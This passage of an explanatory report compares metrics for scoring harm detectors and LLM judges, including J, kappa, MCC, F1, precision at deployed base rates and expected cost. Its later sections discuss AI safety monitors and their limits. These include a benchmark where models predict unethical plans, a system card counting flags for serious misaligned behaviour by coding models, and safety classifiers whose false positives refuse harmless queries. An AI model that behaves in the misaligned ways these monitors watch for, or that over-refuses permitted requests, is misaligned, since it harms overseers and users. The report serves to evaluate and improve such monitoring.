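Shepperd and MacDonell thought that classifiers needed scores based on the confusion matrix, and three well-known ones already compare a detector with guessing: Youden's J (which is closely related to balanced accuracy), Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A perfect detector scores 1 on J, kappa and MCC, and one that flags at random scores 0, however often it flags. But the three scores can still rank two detectors differently.

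### What the scores measure

Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

J = TPR − FPR

A detector that ignores content flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, so its J is zero. The running example has a J of 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items passed, which equals (J + 1) ÷ 2. Guessing scores 50%, and the running example scores 94.5%.

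The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed this measure in 1884, in the debate over Finley's tornado forecasts, and William Youden proposed it again in 1950 for medical tests. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) notes that David Powers introduced it again in 2003 as "bookmaker informedness". Powers worked on language processing, where a program can raise its accuracy by labelling "water" a noun every time.

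Opitz explains the bookmaker with a series of bets. A bettor stakes one coin on each of the detector's labels, and a correct label pays the total number of items divided by the number in that class. In the running example, a correct "harmful" pays 1,000 coins and a correct "harmless" pays just over one. Over 100,000 items, the 90 catches bring in 90,000 coins and the 98,901 correct passes bring in 99,000. Subtracting the 100,000 coins staked leaves a profit of 89,000, or 0.89 per bet, which is J. A bettor on the never-flag detector would break even.

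Cohen's kappa compares the detector's accuracy with that of a guesser who flags the same share of items, f, at random. The guesser's accuracy is

chance = π × f + (1 − π) × (1 − f)

and kappa is the detector's gain over it, as a share of the largest possible gain:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

In the running example, the accuracy expected by chance is 98.81%, and the detector's accuracy is 98.99%. The detector beats chance by 0.18 percentage points out of a possible 1.19, so kappa is 0.15. Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 to measure how much two people agree when they classify the same cases. Weather forecasters call the same formula the Heidke skill score, after Paul Heidke's 1926 work.

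MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of ones and zeros, the detector's flags and the true labels. Brian Matthews introduced it in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. If TP, FP, FN and TN stand for harmful items flagged, harmless items flagged, harmful items missed and harmless items passed, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

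| | Running example | Never-flag detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.9% |
| J | 0.89 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.15 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.27 | 0 (by convention, as the formula gives 0 ÷ 0) |

J, kappa and MCC all put the running example above the never-flag detector, which accuracy does not. But the scores of 0.89, 0.15 and 0.27 would leave very different impressions of the same detector. The reason is that kappa and MCC are both J multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and the flag rate. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) gives the formula for kappa, and Chicco and colleagues derive the one for MCC:

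kappa = J × 2π(1 − π) ÷ (1 − chance)

MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) ÷ (f(1 − f)))

If a detector flags exactly as many items as are harmful, both factors equal 1 and the three scores are identical. The detector in the running example flags eleven times as many items as are harmful, so its kappa and MCC are far below its J.

### Which scores correct for guessing

Opitz gives a formal test of whether a score corrects for guessing. The test is based on the highest value that any randomly guessing classifier can achieve on a large data set, whatever share of items it flags. A score passes if this maximum is well below 1 and depends only on the number of classes. Accuracy fails because its maximum is the share of items in the most common class.

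Opitz calls the correction strict if every guesser gets the same score, and complete if that score is also the same for any number of classes. Balanced accuracy is only strictly corrected, since guessing scores 50% with two classes and 33% with three. Kappa and MCC are completely corrected, because guessing always scores zero. The distinction hardly matters for a detector with only two labels, because balanced accuracy can be rescaled so that guessing scores zero, which gives Youden's J.

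Opitz also remarks that kappa and MCC can be viewed as "a standardized Accuracy", because both start from accuracy and subtract what chance would achieve. For kappa the resemblance to Shepperd and MacDonell's score is very close. Its formula can be rearranged as

kappa = 1 − (detector's error rate ÷ guesser's error rate)

which is Standardised Accuracy with error rates in place of average errors, though kappa's guesser copies the detector's flag rate. MCC divides by a less intuitive quantity, and Opitz finds it harder to interpret for that reason.

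### F1 and the defect predictors

Many researchers use none of these scores and report F1, the version of the F-measure that gives precision and the true positive rate equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR ÷ (precision + TPR) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out harmless items correctly passed (TN), and its value for guessing changes with the share of items that are harmful. A program that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the items are harmful and 0.002 if one in a thousand is.

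Shepperd later studied how much this matters in research on software defects, where classifiers predict which parts of a program contain faults. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, give three small examples of what can go wrong:

| TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

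The classifier in the top row is no better than guessing, yet it has the same F1 as the useful one below it. The classifier in the bottom row is worse than guessing but has the highest F1.

To see how often this happens, the two researchers searched for studies published since 2014 that reported both F1 and MCC. They found eight, containing 4,017 comparisons between pairs of classifiers on the same data. In 927 of them (23%), the classifier with the higher F1 did not have the higher MCC. They concluded that almost a quarter of published results based on F1 are likely to be wrong.

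That conclusion assumes that MCC is right whenever the two scores disagree. The review shows that the choice of score often changes the result, but comparing MCC with J might also have produced many reversals. Reversals were more common when the classifiers had similar F1 scores. Among the third of comparisons with the smallest differences in F1, 34% changed direction, compared with 14% among the third with the largest. The comparisons were also unevenly spread across papers, with one supplying 1,512 and another only 14.

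The result may not carry over to very rare harms, because about 13.5% of the components in the typical data set were defective. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that kappa is the harmonic mean of two ratios and MCC is their geometric mean. When correctly passed items vastly outnumber everything else, these ratios come very close to precision and the true positive rate. Kappa is then almost the same as F1, so switching from one to the other would make little difference. In the running example, F1 is 0.151 and kappa is 0.150.

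### The dispute over kappa and MCC

Delgado and Tibau review a long-standing complaint that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. The detector in the running example labels 99% of items correctly but has a kappa of only 0.15. This low score isn't unfair, because the never-flag detector shows that 99% accuracy is unimpressive here.

Their own objection is that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. In one of their examples, a classifier has one catch, one correct pass and five false alarms, while the number of misses grows. With 5 misses, both kappa and MCC are −0.67. With 50, MCC falls to −0.81, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.19. With 500, kappa is −0.02, which makes the classifier look almost as good as guessing.

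This flaw is real, but it affects only classifiers that already do worse than guessing. If a two-class detector does better than guessing, an extra miss or false alarm always lowers both kappa and MCC, because the numerator of each formula stays the same or shrinks while the denominator grows. A publisher would have little reason to choose between two detectors with negative scores, so the flaw should rarely affect a real decision.

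A more important limitation is that some detectors cannot reach kappa's upper bound of 1, a pitfall listed in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021). The detector in the running example flags so many harmless items that, at the same flag rate, its kappa would be only 0.17 even if it caught every harmful one. A reader who sees its kappa of 0.15 on a scale that ends at 1 would not realize that this is close to the best possible result for its flag rate.

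Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Zhu (2020), in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, disputes its reputation as a balanced measure, reporting that it "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and is unsuitable there. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traces the claim that MCC is "generally regarded" as balanced to anonymous Wikipedia editors.

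MCC's supporters see useful information in what Zhu counts as deterioration. Chicco and colleagues discuss a test that catches 100 of 101 positive cases but raises 5,000 false alarms among 99,900 negative ones. Its J is 0.94, but its MCC is only 0.14. They read the low MCC as a warning that at least one of four rates is poor, in this case precision, which is about 2%. A high J guarantees only that three of the four are high: the true positive rate, the share of harmless items passed, and either precision or the share of passed items that are harmless. When harmful items are rare, precision is the rate that J doesn't guarantee.

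The warning matters to anyone tuning a detector. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold in the running example so that the detector catches 92% of harmful items instead of 90%, and its false positive rate doubles to 2%. J rises from 0.89 to 0.90. But in 100,000 items, the detector catches only two more harmful items and raises 999 more false alarms. Kappa drops from 0.15 to 0.08 and MCC from 0.27 to 0.20.

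Chicco and colleagues warn against taking a low MCC as a sign that a detector is barely better than guessing. They imagine three students who copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J recovers the share copied regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes", but MCC generally doesn't. Chicco and colleagues still recommend MCC by default, provided that both classes matter equally and that reliable flags matter as much as catching actual cases. They recommend J for measuring how far a detector is from guessing, which is what Shepperd and MacDonell wanted to do.

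Other papers favor J more generally. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) argues for replacing accuracy and F1 with J because J gives no credit for guessing. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures such as balanced accuracy for imbalanced data. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* proposes a weighted average of J and kappa as a compromise. Users must choose a number that sets the weights, so two publishers could report different scores for the same results.

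### Choosing a judge at Meta

AI companies often compare models by the share of their replies that break a rule. They rely on a judge, usually another language model, to label each reply. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper largely from Meta, argue that companies should choose judges by balanced accuracy. If a model truly breaks the rule in a share x of its replies, the judge will on average flag

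measured rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

When the company compares two models, the false positive rate cancels out, and the measured difference is J times the true difference. If one model breaks the rule in 10% of replies and another in 5%, a judge with a J of 0.6 will show a gap of 3 percentage points. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that judges sometimes favour their own replies or those of related models.

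They dismiss kappa as a measure of agreement between raters, and they overstate the case when they write that "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known." Gilbert knew exactly when tornadoes had occurred, and his constant forecast still beat Finley's on accuracy. J itself gives guessing a score of zero, as they point out, and balanced accuracy passes Opitz's test. Their better argument against kappa is that it changes with the mix of cases in the test set, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

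The paper describes two judges tested on 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% were violations. It does not give their kappa or Matthews coefficient, but both can be calculated from the counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless replies passed | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
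| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 |

Judge A scores clearly higher on J, judge B scores higher on kappa, and the two nearly tie on MCC. The scores disagree because they differ in how much they fall when a judge flags more often. Correction for chance cannot explain the disagreement, since all three scores are zero for guessing. Judge A flags 19.6% of replies and judge B flags 11.6%, and A's J is 25% higher than B's. Kappa multiplies J by the same 2π(1 − π) for both judges, then divides by 1 − chance, which is 37% larger for A and more than cancels its lead. MCC's divisor, √(f(1 − f)), is 24% larger for A, which almost exactly cancels the lead.

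Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because it preserves more of the difference between models. But they leave out random variation in the number of flags, which can hide a difference even when J is high. For example, they compare two other judges on 200 violations and 800 harmless replies. The bold judge catches 50 violations with 20 false alarms, and the cautious one catches 40 with none. The bold judge has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20, and they call it better.

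Suppose these judges each label 1,000 replies from a model that breaks the rule 20% of the time and 1,000 from a model that breaks it 25% of the time. On average, the bold judge flags 70 replies from the first model and 81 from the second, while the cautious judge flags 40 and 50. The bold judge's gap is slightly wider, but its standard deviation is about 12 flags, compared with 9 for the cautious judge. The cautious judge therefore ranks the models correctly about 86% of the time, and the bold judge about 83%.

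MCC ranks this pair correctly, with 0.41 for the cautious judge and 0.35 for the bold one. For models with similar violation rates, the measured gap between them, relative to its random variation, is proportional to J ÷ √(f(1 − f)). MCC is the same quantity multiplied by √(π(1 − π)), a factor that is identical for all judges tested on the same replies. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that MCC grows as a classifier's decisions become more lopsided. Opitz counts this against MCC, but it is an advantage when the aim is to rank models from a limited sample.

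The paper's main evidence for balanced accuracy is a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had three judges with random true and false positive rates, and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Collot and colleagues then calculated each score on a separate labelled test set and checked how often choosing a judge by that score would have selected the best one.

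| Score used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Accuracy's average loss was more than twice as high on test sets with 0.5% to 5% violations as on those with 30% to 70%, while balanced accuracy's loss was only slightly higher. This is good evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy or F1, but the simulation didn't test kappa or MCC. Its random judges are also unrealistic, since half of them flag harmless replies more often than violations. Part of balanced accuracy's success may come from avoiding judges that no company would consider, and its lead could be smaller among competent ones.

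A company that wants to find violations, and not just compare models, would choose between judges A and B by weighing extra catches against extra false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, or four per extra catch. With 917 harmless replies and 83 violations, one catch is worth about 11 false alarms under J, so A scores higher. Accuracy gives them equal weight, so B scores higher on that measure. In the running example, one catch would be worth 999 false alarms under J because harmful items are so rare. Collot and colleagues accept that safety teams may have other priorities, such as catching as many violations as possible, and advise also checking the confusion matrix and the error rates for each class.

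## The case for error rates and precision at the deployed base rate

J, kappa and MCC each weigh catches against false alarms in a way that no safety team chose. The fourth position avoids this by reporting the two kinds of error separately. A publisher gives the true and false positive rates at the operating point, then calculates how many items the detector will flag in real traffic and what share of those flags will be correct. That share depends on the base rate in deployment, which is usually far lower than in the test set.

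### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

In computer security, this argument goes back at least to Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which applied it to programs that monitor a network for signs of a break-in. He argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of these programs more than missed attacks do.

In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined an office with a few dozen computers and one security officer. The computers log a million records a day, and an average break-in leaves traces in about ten of them, so he treated every ten records as one event. With two attempted break-ins a day, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 events.

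Suppose a detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. It flags about 102 events a day, of which only two are real break-ins. One officer might manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about the alarms long before precision fell that low. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If it then caught only 70% of break-ins, its precision would fall only to 58%, so the false positive rate matters much more here than the detection rate.

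Axelsson concluded that evaluators should judge false alarms "in relation to how many intrusions one would expect to detect" rather than to the number of harmless events. He compared his requirement with published test results, using the best figure when a study gave a range. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted their results would hold on real networks.

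He admitted that his base rate was an assumption. He had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. From these he judged that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. That judgment is weaker than the arithmetic, because a content moderator whose whole job is opening flagged items may be more patient than an officer with other duties.

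### From error rates to precision

As in the first section, catches make up π × TPR of all items and false alarms (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For the running example, this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%, which means about 11 false alarms for every true one. Dividing one share by the other gives a form that is easier to reason with:

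true alarms ÷ false alarms = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (TPR ÷ FPR)

The detector in the running example is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful item as a harmless one. But harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so there are 999 false alarms for every 90 correct flags. Catching every harmful item would only raise precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15.3%.

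Half the alerts are true when the two shares are equal, which happens when

FPR = TPR × π ÷ (1 − π)

For the running example that is 0.09%, which is also the rate at which the detector would be as accurate as the never-flag detector. For nine in ten alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%, a hundredth of its present level. The next table keeps the detector's error rates fixed and changes only the traffic.

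| Base rate | Flags per million items | Precision | FPR at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 91% | 10% |
| 1% | 18,900 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.0001% | 10,001 | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

Between the third row and the last, the number of flags falls by only 8%, but precision falls by a factor of about 900. An operator can therefore use the false positive rate alone to decide how many reviewers to hire, but needs the base rate to know how much harm they will find.

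Results in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) show this effect. Language models were asked whether individual online comments were toxic, first on a data set in which 10.8% of comments were toxic, and then with enough harmless comments removed to make the two classes equal. Llama-3 caught 98% of the toxic comments both times, but its precision was 28% on the full set compared with 76% on the balanced one, and its F1 was 44 compared with 86.

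The balanced results were enough to predict that fall. They imply that Llama-3 wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless comments. With a recall of 98%, a false positive rate of 30% and a base rate of 10.8%, the formula gives a precision of 28%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it gives 0.3%. The prediction is so accurate because the harmless comments in both tests came from the same source.

### A benchmark that sets a base rate

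*PreAct-Bench* (June 2026) includes this calculation in its results. It tests whether a language model can predict from the early steps of a plan that it will end in misconduct. In one example, a professor standardises the grading of a large course, and every step looks fair until the last two, when the professor secretly raises the marks of chosen students. The model sees only the steps before those two. The benchmark has 1,000 paired plans, ethical and unethical, in fields such as law, politics and cybersecurity.

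*PreAct-Bench* recalculates each monitor's precision for a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. It describes these thresholds as lenient, but none of the seven models in its main comparison met both. The table shows four of them alongside the running example. The last column, which is not in the benchmark, converts precision to a base rate of 0.1%.

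| Monitor | Harmful cases missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | unknown |
| Running example | 10% | 88.7% | 8.3% |

Two of the monitors came close to meeting both thresholds, and a few models met them in single fields. GPT-5.4, for instance, met them on academic plans and raised no false alarms there, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on much rarer harms. Even if the test had included 1,000 harmless plans, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of 0.3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that could mean a precision of only 19%.

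The running example would pass comfortably, although eleven of its twelve flags would be wrong in the traffic this report assumes. Such a standard therefore depends heavily on its base rate. The 8% is the approximate share of malicious requests that earlier research found among chatbot users, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that it is only a proxy for how often AI models misbehave.

The calculation still shows differences that the benchmark's F1 scores don't. Gemma3-27B had a slightly higher average F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.84 versus 0.82), but about two thirds of Gemma3-27B's flags would be wrong at a base rate of 8%. The smaller Gemma3-4B flagged almost everything in four of the five fields. Its F1 in those fields was 0.67, but its precision would be 8%, the same as the base rate.

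### What AI companies report

Companies that run detectors on live traffic tend to publish the flag rate. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version described in 2025 refused 0.38% of production queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 0.05% for the January 2026 system. They measured this in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged a month of real queries without acting on them. In every 100,000 queries, refusals would fall from 380 to 50.

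The new design may explain only a small part of that improvement. In the same paper, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, and an intermediate version had a rate of 0.036%, lower than the final system's.

A flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be, because it includes every false alarm. When harmful queries are very rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, a twentieth of the running example's. But we can't tell from the flag rate how many of the 50 refusals per 100,000 queries were correct. If the system catches 90% of harmful queries, nine of the 50 are correct when one query in 10,000 is harmful, and about one is correct when one in 100,000 is. The flag rate also needs a detection rate beside it, because a detector that never flags anything would have a perfect refusal rate of zero. Cunningham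 and colleagues' evidence on detection comes from staged tests, and Anthropic's nuclear classifier likewise came with error rates for artificial prompts only.

Later announcements use other units. Anthropic said when it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. One session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85%. In a fallback, a less capable model answers a flagged request. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

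Users can learn from these statements whether the product will interrupt them less often. The statements are less useful for judging the detector, because a percentage cut doesn't show how many fallbacks remain, and a company could achieve the same cut by raising the threshold and missing more harm. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger for harmful content, but detection rates from before and after the update would have been more informative.

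OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for how safely the model responds to difficult prompts without the safeguards used in deployment. OpenAI chose prompts that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This warning is valuable because it stops readers from multiplying a test result by the number of ChatGPT users.

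The card also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor had the same false positive rate for both models, its false alarms on Sol could not have exceeded its total flags on Astra, so at least about half of Sol's flags must have been correct. Readers cannot check that assumption, and a flag count published without error rates rarely supports even this limited a conclusion.

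Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) follow a more complete practice in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, then use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit on average. They report the monitor's actual false positive rate, the share of unsafe outputs it caught, and how early it caught them.

Their method also needs a large calibration set when the limit is very low. Even if no harmless example in the set raises an alarm, the set must contain at least 1 ÷ limit − 1 harmless examples. The running example needs a limit of 0.09% for half its alerts to be true, which would take about 1,110 harmless examples. A limit of 0.01% would take 9,999. Schirmer and colleagues tested limits including 5%, which at a base rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 false alarms for every true one.

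### What open guard models report

Guard models are classifiers that developers can download to screen a chatbot's prompts and replies. Their publishers mostly report F1 on public test sets. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares a small guard model of the same name with six larger ones, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, by macro-averaged F1 on nine such sets. On prompts, GLiGuard averages 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best model, PolyGuard, and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4.

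Zaratiana and colleagues say they follow the standard protocol set by WildGuard, an earlier guard model. Using the same measure makes it easy to compare a new model with old ones, but readers cannot recover the two error rates from an F1 score. Suppose half the items in a test set are harmful. One detector misses 20% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, while another misses 2% and wrongly flags 20%. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.89, because swapping the two error rates on a balanced set swaps the F1 scores of the two classes.

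In 100,000 items at a base rate of 0.1%, the cautious detector catches 80 harmful items and raises 1,998 false alarms, while the eager one catches 98 and raises 19,980. A developer choosing between them would want to know this, but their identical scores would not show it. Publishers of guard models can't know the base rate of every customer's traffic, so they can't give one precision figure that suits everyone. They do have the counts needed to report both error rates, and each customer could use those rates to calculate precision at its own base rate.

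### Ranking detectors with two numbers

Error rates do not always show which of two detectors is better. A detector that catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms is better for any purpose, and Axelsson described a way to settle some less obvious cases. An operator can run a detector on a random half of the items and let the rest through, which halves both its detection rate and its false positive rate. Used this way, the running example would catch 45% of harmful items with a false positive rate of 0.5%. A rival that catches 40% with a false positive rate of 0.5% is therefore worse, even though its false positive rate is lower than the running example's original 1%.

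Another way is to compare detectors by the ratio of TPR to FPR because, by the second formula above, the detector with the higher ratio has the higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses this ratio to compare tools for detecting invented citations in scientific papers. It finds that when 2% of citations are fake, the best independent tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision of about 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have about 10%.

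But Gemini catches only 48% of the fake citations, while Claude catches 92%. Ranking by precision favours detectors that flag only the easiest cases. Kim and colleagues accept that some users should rank by detection rate instead, depending on reviewers' capacity and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Detectors would be easier to compare if publishers agreed on one or two false positive rates, such as 0.1% and 0.01%, and reported how much harm each detector catches at those rates.

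### When the base rate is unknown

Many publishers don't know the deployed base rate, and it can change with the news, the users or the definition of harm. They can still publish both error rates and a short table of precision at several base rates. Most of the base rates in the first section fall between 0.01% and 0.2%. Over that range, the running example's precision rises from 0.9% to 15%, so an operator can expect most flags to be wrong even without knowing the exact base rate.

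A publisher who gives only one precision figure could choose a flattering base rate. With a base rate of 8%, the publisher could report 89% precision for the running example. Readers therefore need to know where the base rate came from and whether it counts messages, conversations or users. The choice of base rate matters less for comparing products, because it cancels out of the ratio. Kim and colleagues varied the share of fake citations from 1% to 5% and found that the ranking by precision stayed essentially the same.

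### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 8.3% may be adequate if flags are easy to check. The January 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers relies on this. Its first stage reads signals from inside the language model, which takes almost no extra compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more compute. The system refuses only about 50 of every 5,500 exchanges that the first stage sends on. This would make the first stage unusable as a detector on its own, but it filters out more than 94% of the traffic the second stage would otherwise have to check.

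A second stage can also improve precision substantially. Suppose the detector in the running example sends its 90 catches and 999 false alarms to a reviewer who confirms 90% of the harmful items and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 catches and about 50 false alarms, a precision of 62%. This assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong about items that fooled the detector than about other items, which is probably optimistic.

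The consequences of a flag also matter. A Fable 5 user whose harmless biology question triggers the classifier gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic accepted many such false positives at launch because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, point out that flagging a citation amounts to accusing a named author, and recommend treating a flag only as a reason for a person to look at the citation. Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond to signals.

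Publishers should therefore report error rates for the whole process as well as for the detector, and say what happens to flagged items. They should also be careful about assuming that human reviewers stay equally alert at any precision. Axelsson recalled old advice that an intruder should try to get past burglar alarms during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

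## The case for comparing costs with the best fixed decision

The detector in the running example raises eleven false alarms for every harmful item it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the fifth position is that the score should include this judgement.

### Expected cost

Suppose a miss costs c_miss, a false alarm costs c_alarm and correct labels cost nothing. A detector's expected cost per item is then

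EC = π × (1 − TPR) × c_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × c_alarm

The costs can be in money, reviewers' time or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. A policy that always gives the same answer can either flag nothing, which costs π × c_miss per item, or flag everything, which costs (1 − π) × c_alarm. Luciana Ferrer, a computer scientist in Argentina, recommends in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* dividing the detector's cost by the cheaper of these two. The result is the normalised expected cost:

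NEC = EC ÷ min(π × c_miss, (1 − π) × c_alarm)

A perfect detector scores 0. A score of 1 means the detector does no better than the best fixed decision, and a score above 1 means it does worse.

This baseline is at least as demanding as random guessing. Flagging a share f of items at random has an expected cost equal to a weighted average of the costs of flagging everything and flagging nothing, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Any detector with an NEC below 1 therefore also beats random guessing, whatever share is flagged.

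In 100,000 items, the detector in the running example misses 10 harmful items and raises 999 false alarms. If each error costs one unit, the detector costs 1,009 and never flagging costs 100, so the detector's NEC is about 10. If a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm still costs one, the detector costs 1,999 and never flagging costs 10,000, so its NEC is about 0.20.

With equal costs, EC is one minus accuracy, so an NEC of 10 is equivalent to the first section's finding that the never-flag detector is more accurate. Balanced accuracy is another special case. In the running example, it weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives an NEC of 0.11, or 1 − J.

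### The break-even cost ratio

A detector is cheaper than never flagging if the harm it catches is worth more than its false alarms cost:

π × TPR × c_miss > (1 − π) × FPR × c_alarm

Dividing through gives the smallest ratio of costs at which the detector is worth using:

c_miss ÷ c_alarm > (1 − π) × FPR ÷ (π × TPR)

In the running example, the break-even ratio is 999 ÷ 90, or 11.1. This is the number of false alarms per catch, so it contains the same information as precision and depends just as heavily on the base rate. If only 0.01% of items were harmful, the ratio would be 111.

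If missing a harmful item costs more than about 9,890 times as much as flagging a harmless one, flagging everything costs less than using the detector. This upper limit is the number of harmless items the detector passes for each harmful one it misses, here 98,901 ÷ 10.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Detector's cost per 100,000 items | Never flagging | Flagging everything | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
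| 1 | 1,009 | 100 | 99,900 | 10.1 |
| 11.1 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 99,900 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 10,000 | 99,900 | 0.20 |
| 999 | 10,989 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 0.11 |
| 9,890 | 99,900 | 989,000 | 99,900 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,999 | 10,000,000 | 99,900 | 10.0 |

The detector is therefore worth running for any ratio between 11.1 and 9,890, but a different threshold might be better. In an example from an earlier section, an engineer lowers the threshold to catch 92% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 2%. This adds two catches and 999 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

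These figures leave out the cost of running the detector. Turney's 1995 paper on medical diagnosis, *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, added the price of each test to the cost of errors and divided the total by a standard cost so that results from different data sets could be compared. If scanning one item cost a hundredth as much as a false alarm, scanning 100,000 items would add 1,000 units of cost, and the running example's break-even ratio would double to about 22.

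### Why Ferrer prefers it to F1 and MCC

Ferrer objects that F1 and MCC reward detectors for how often they flag, which is neither good nor bad in itself. For F1, this is clear from a rearranged formula:

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) ÷ (harmful items + flagged items)

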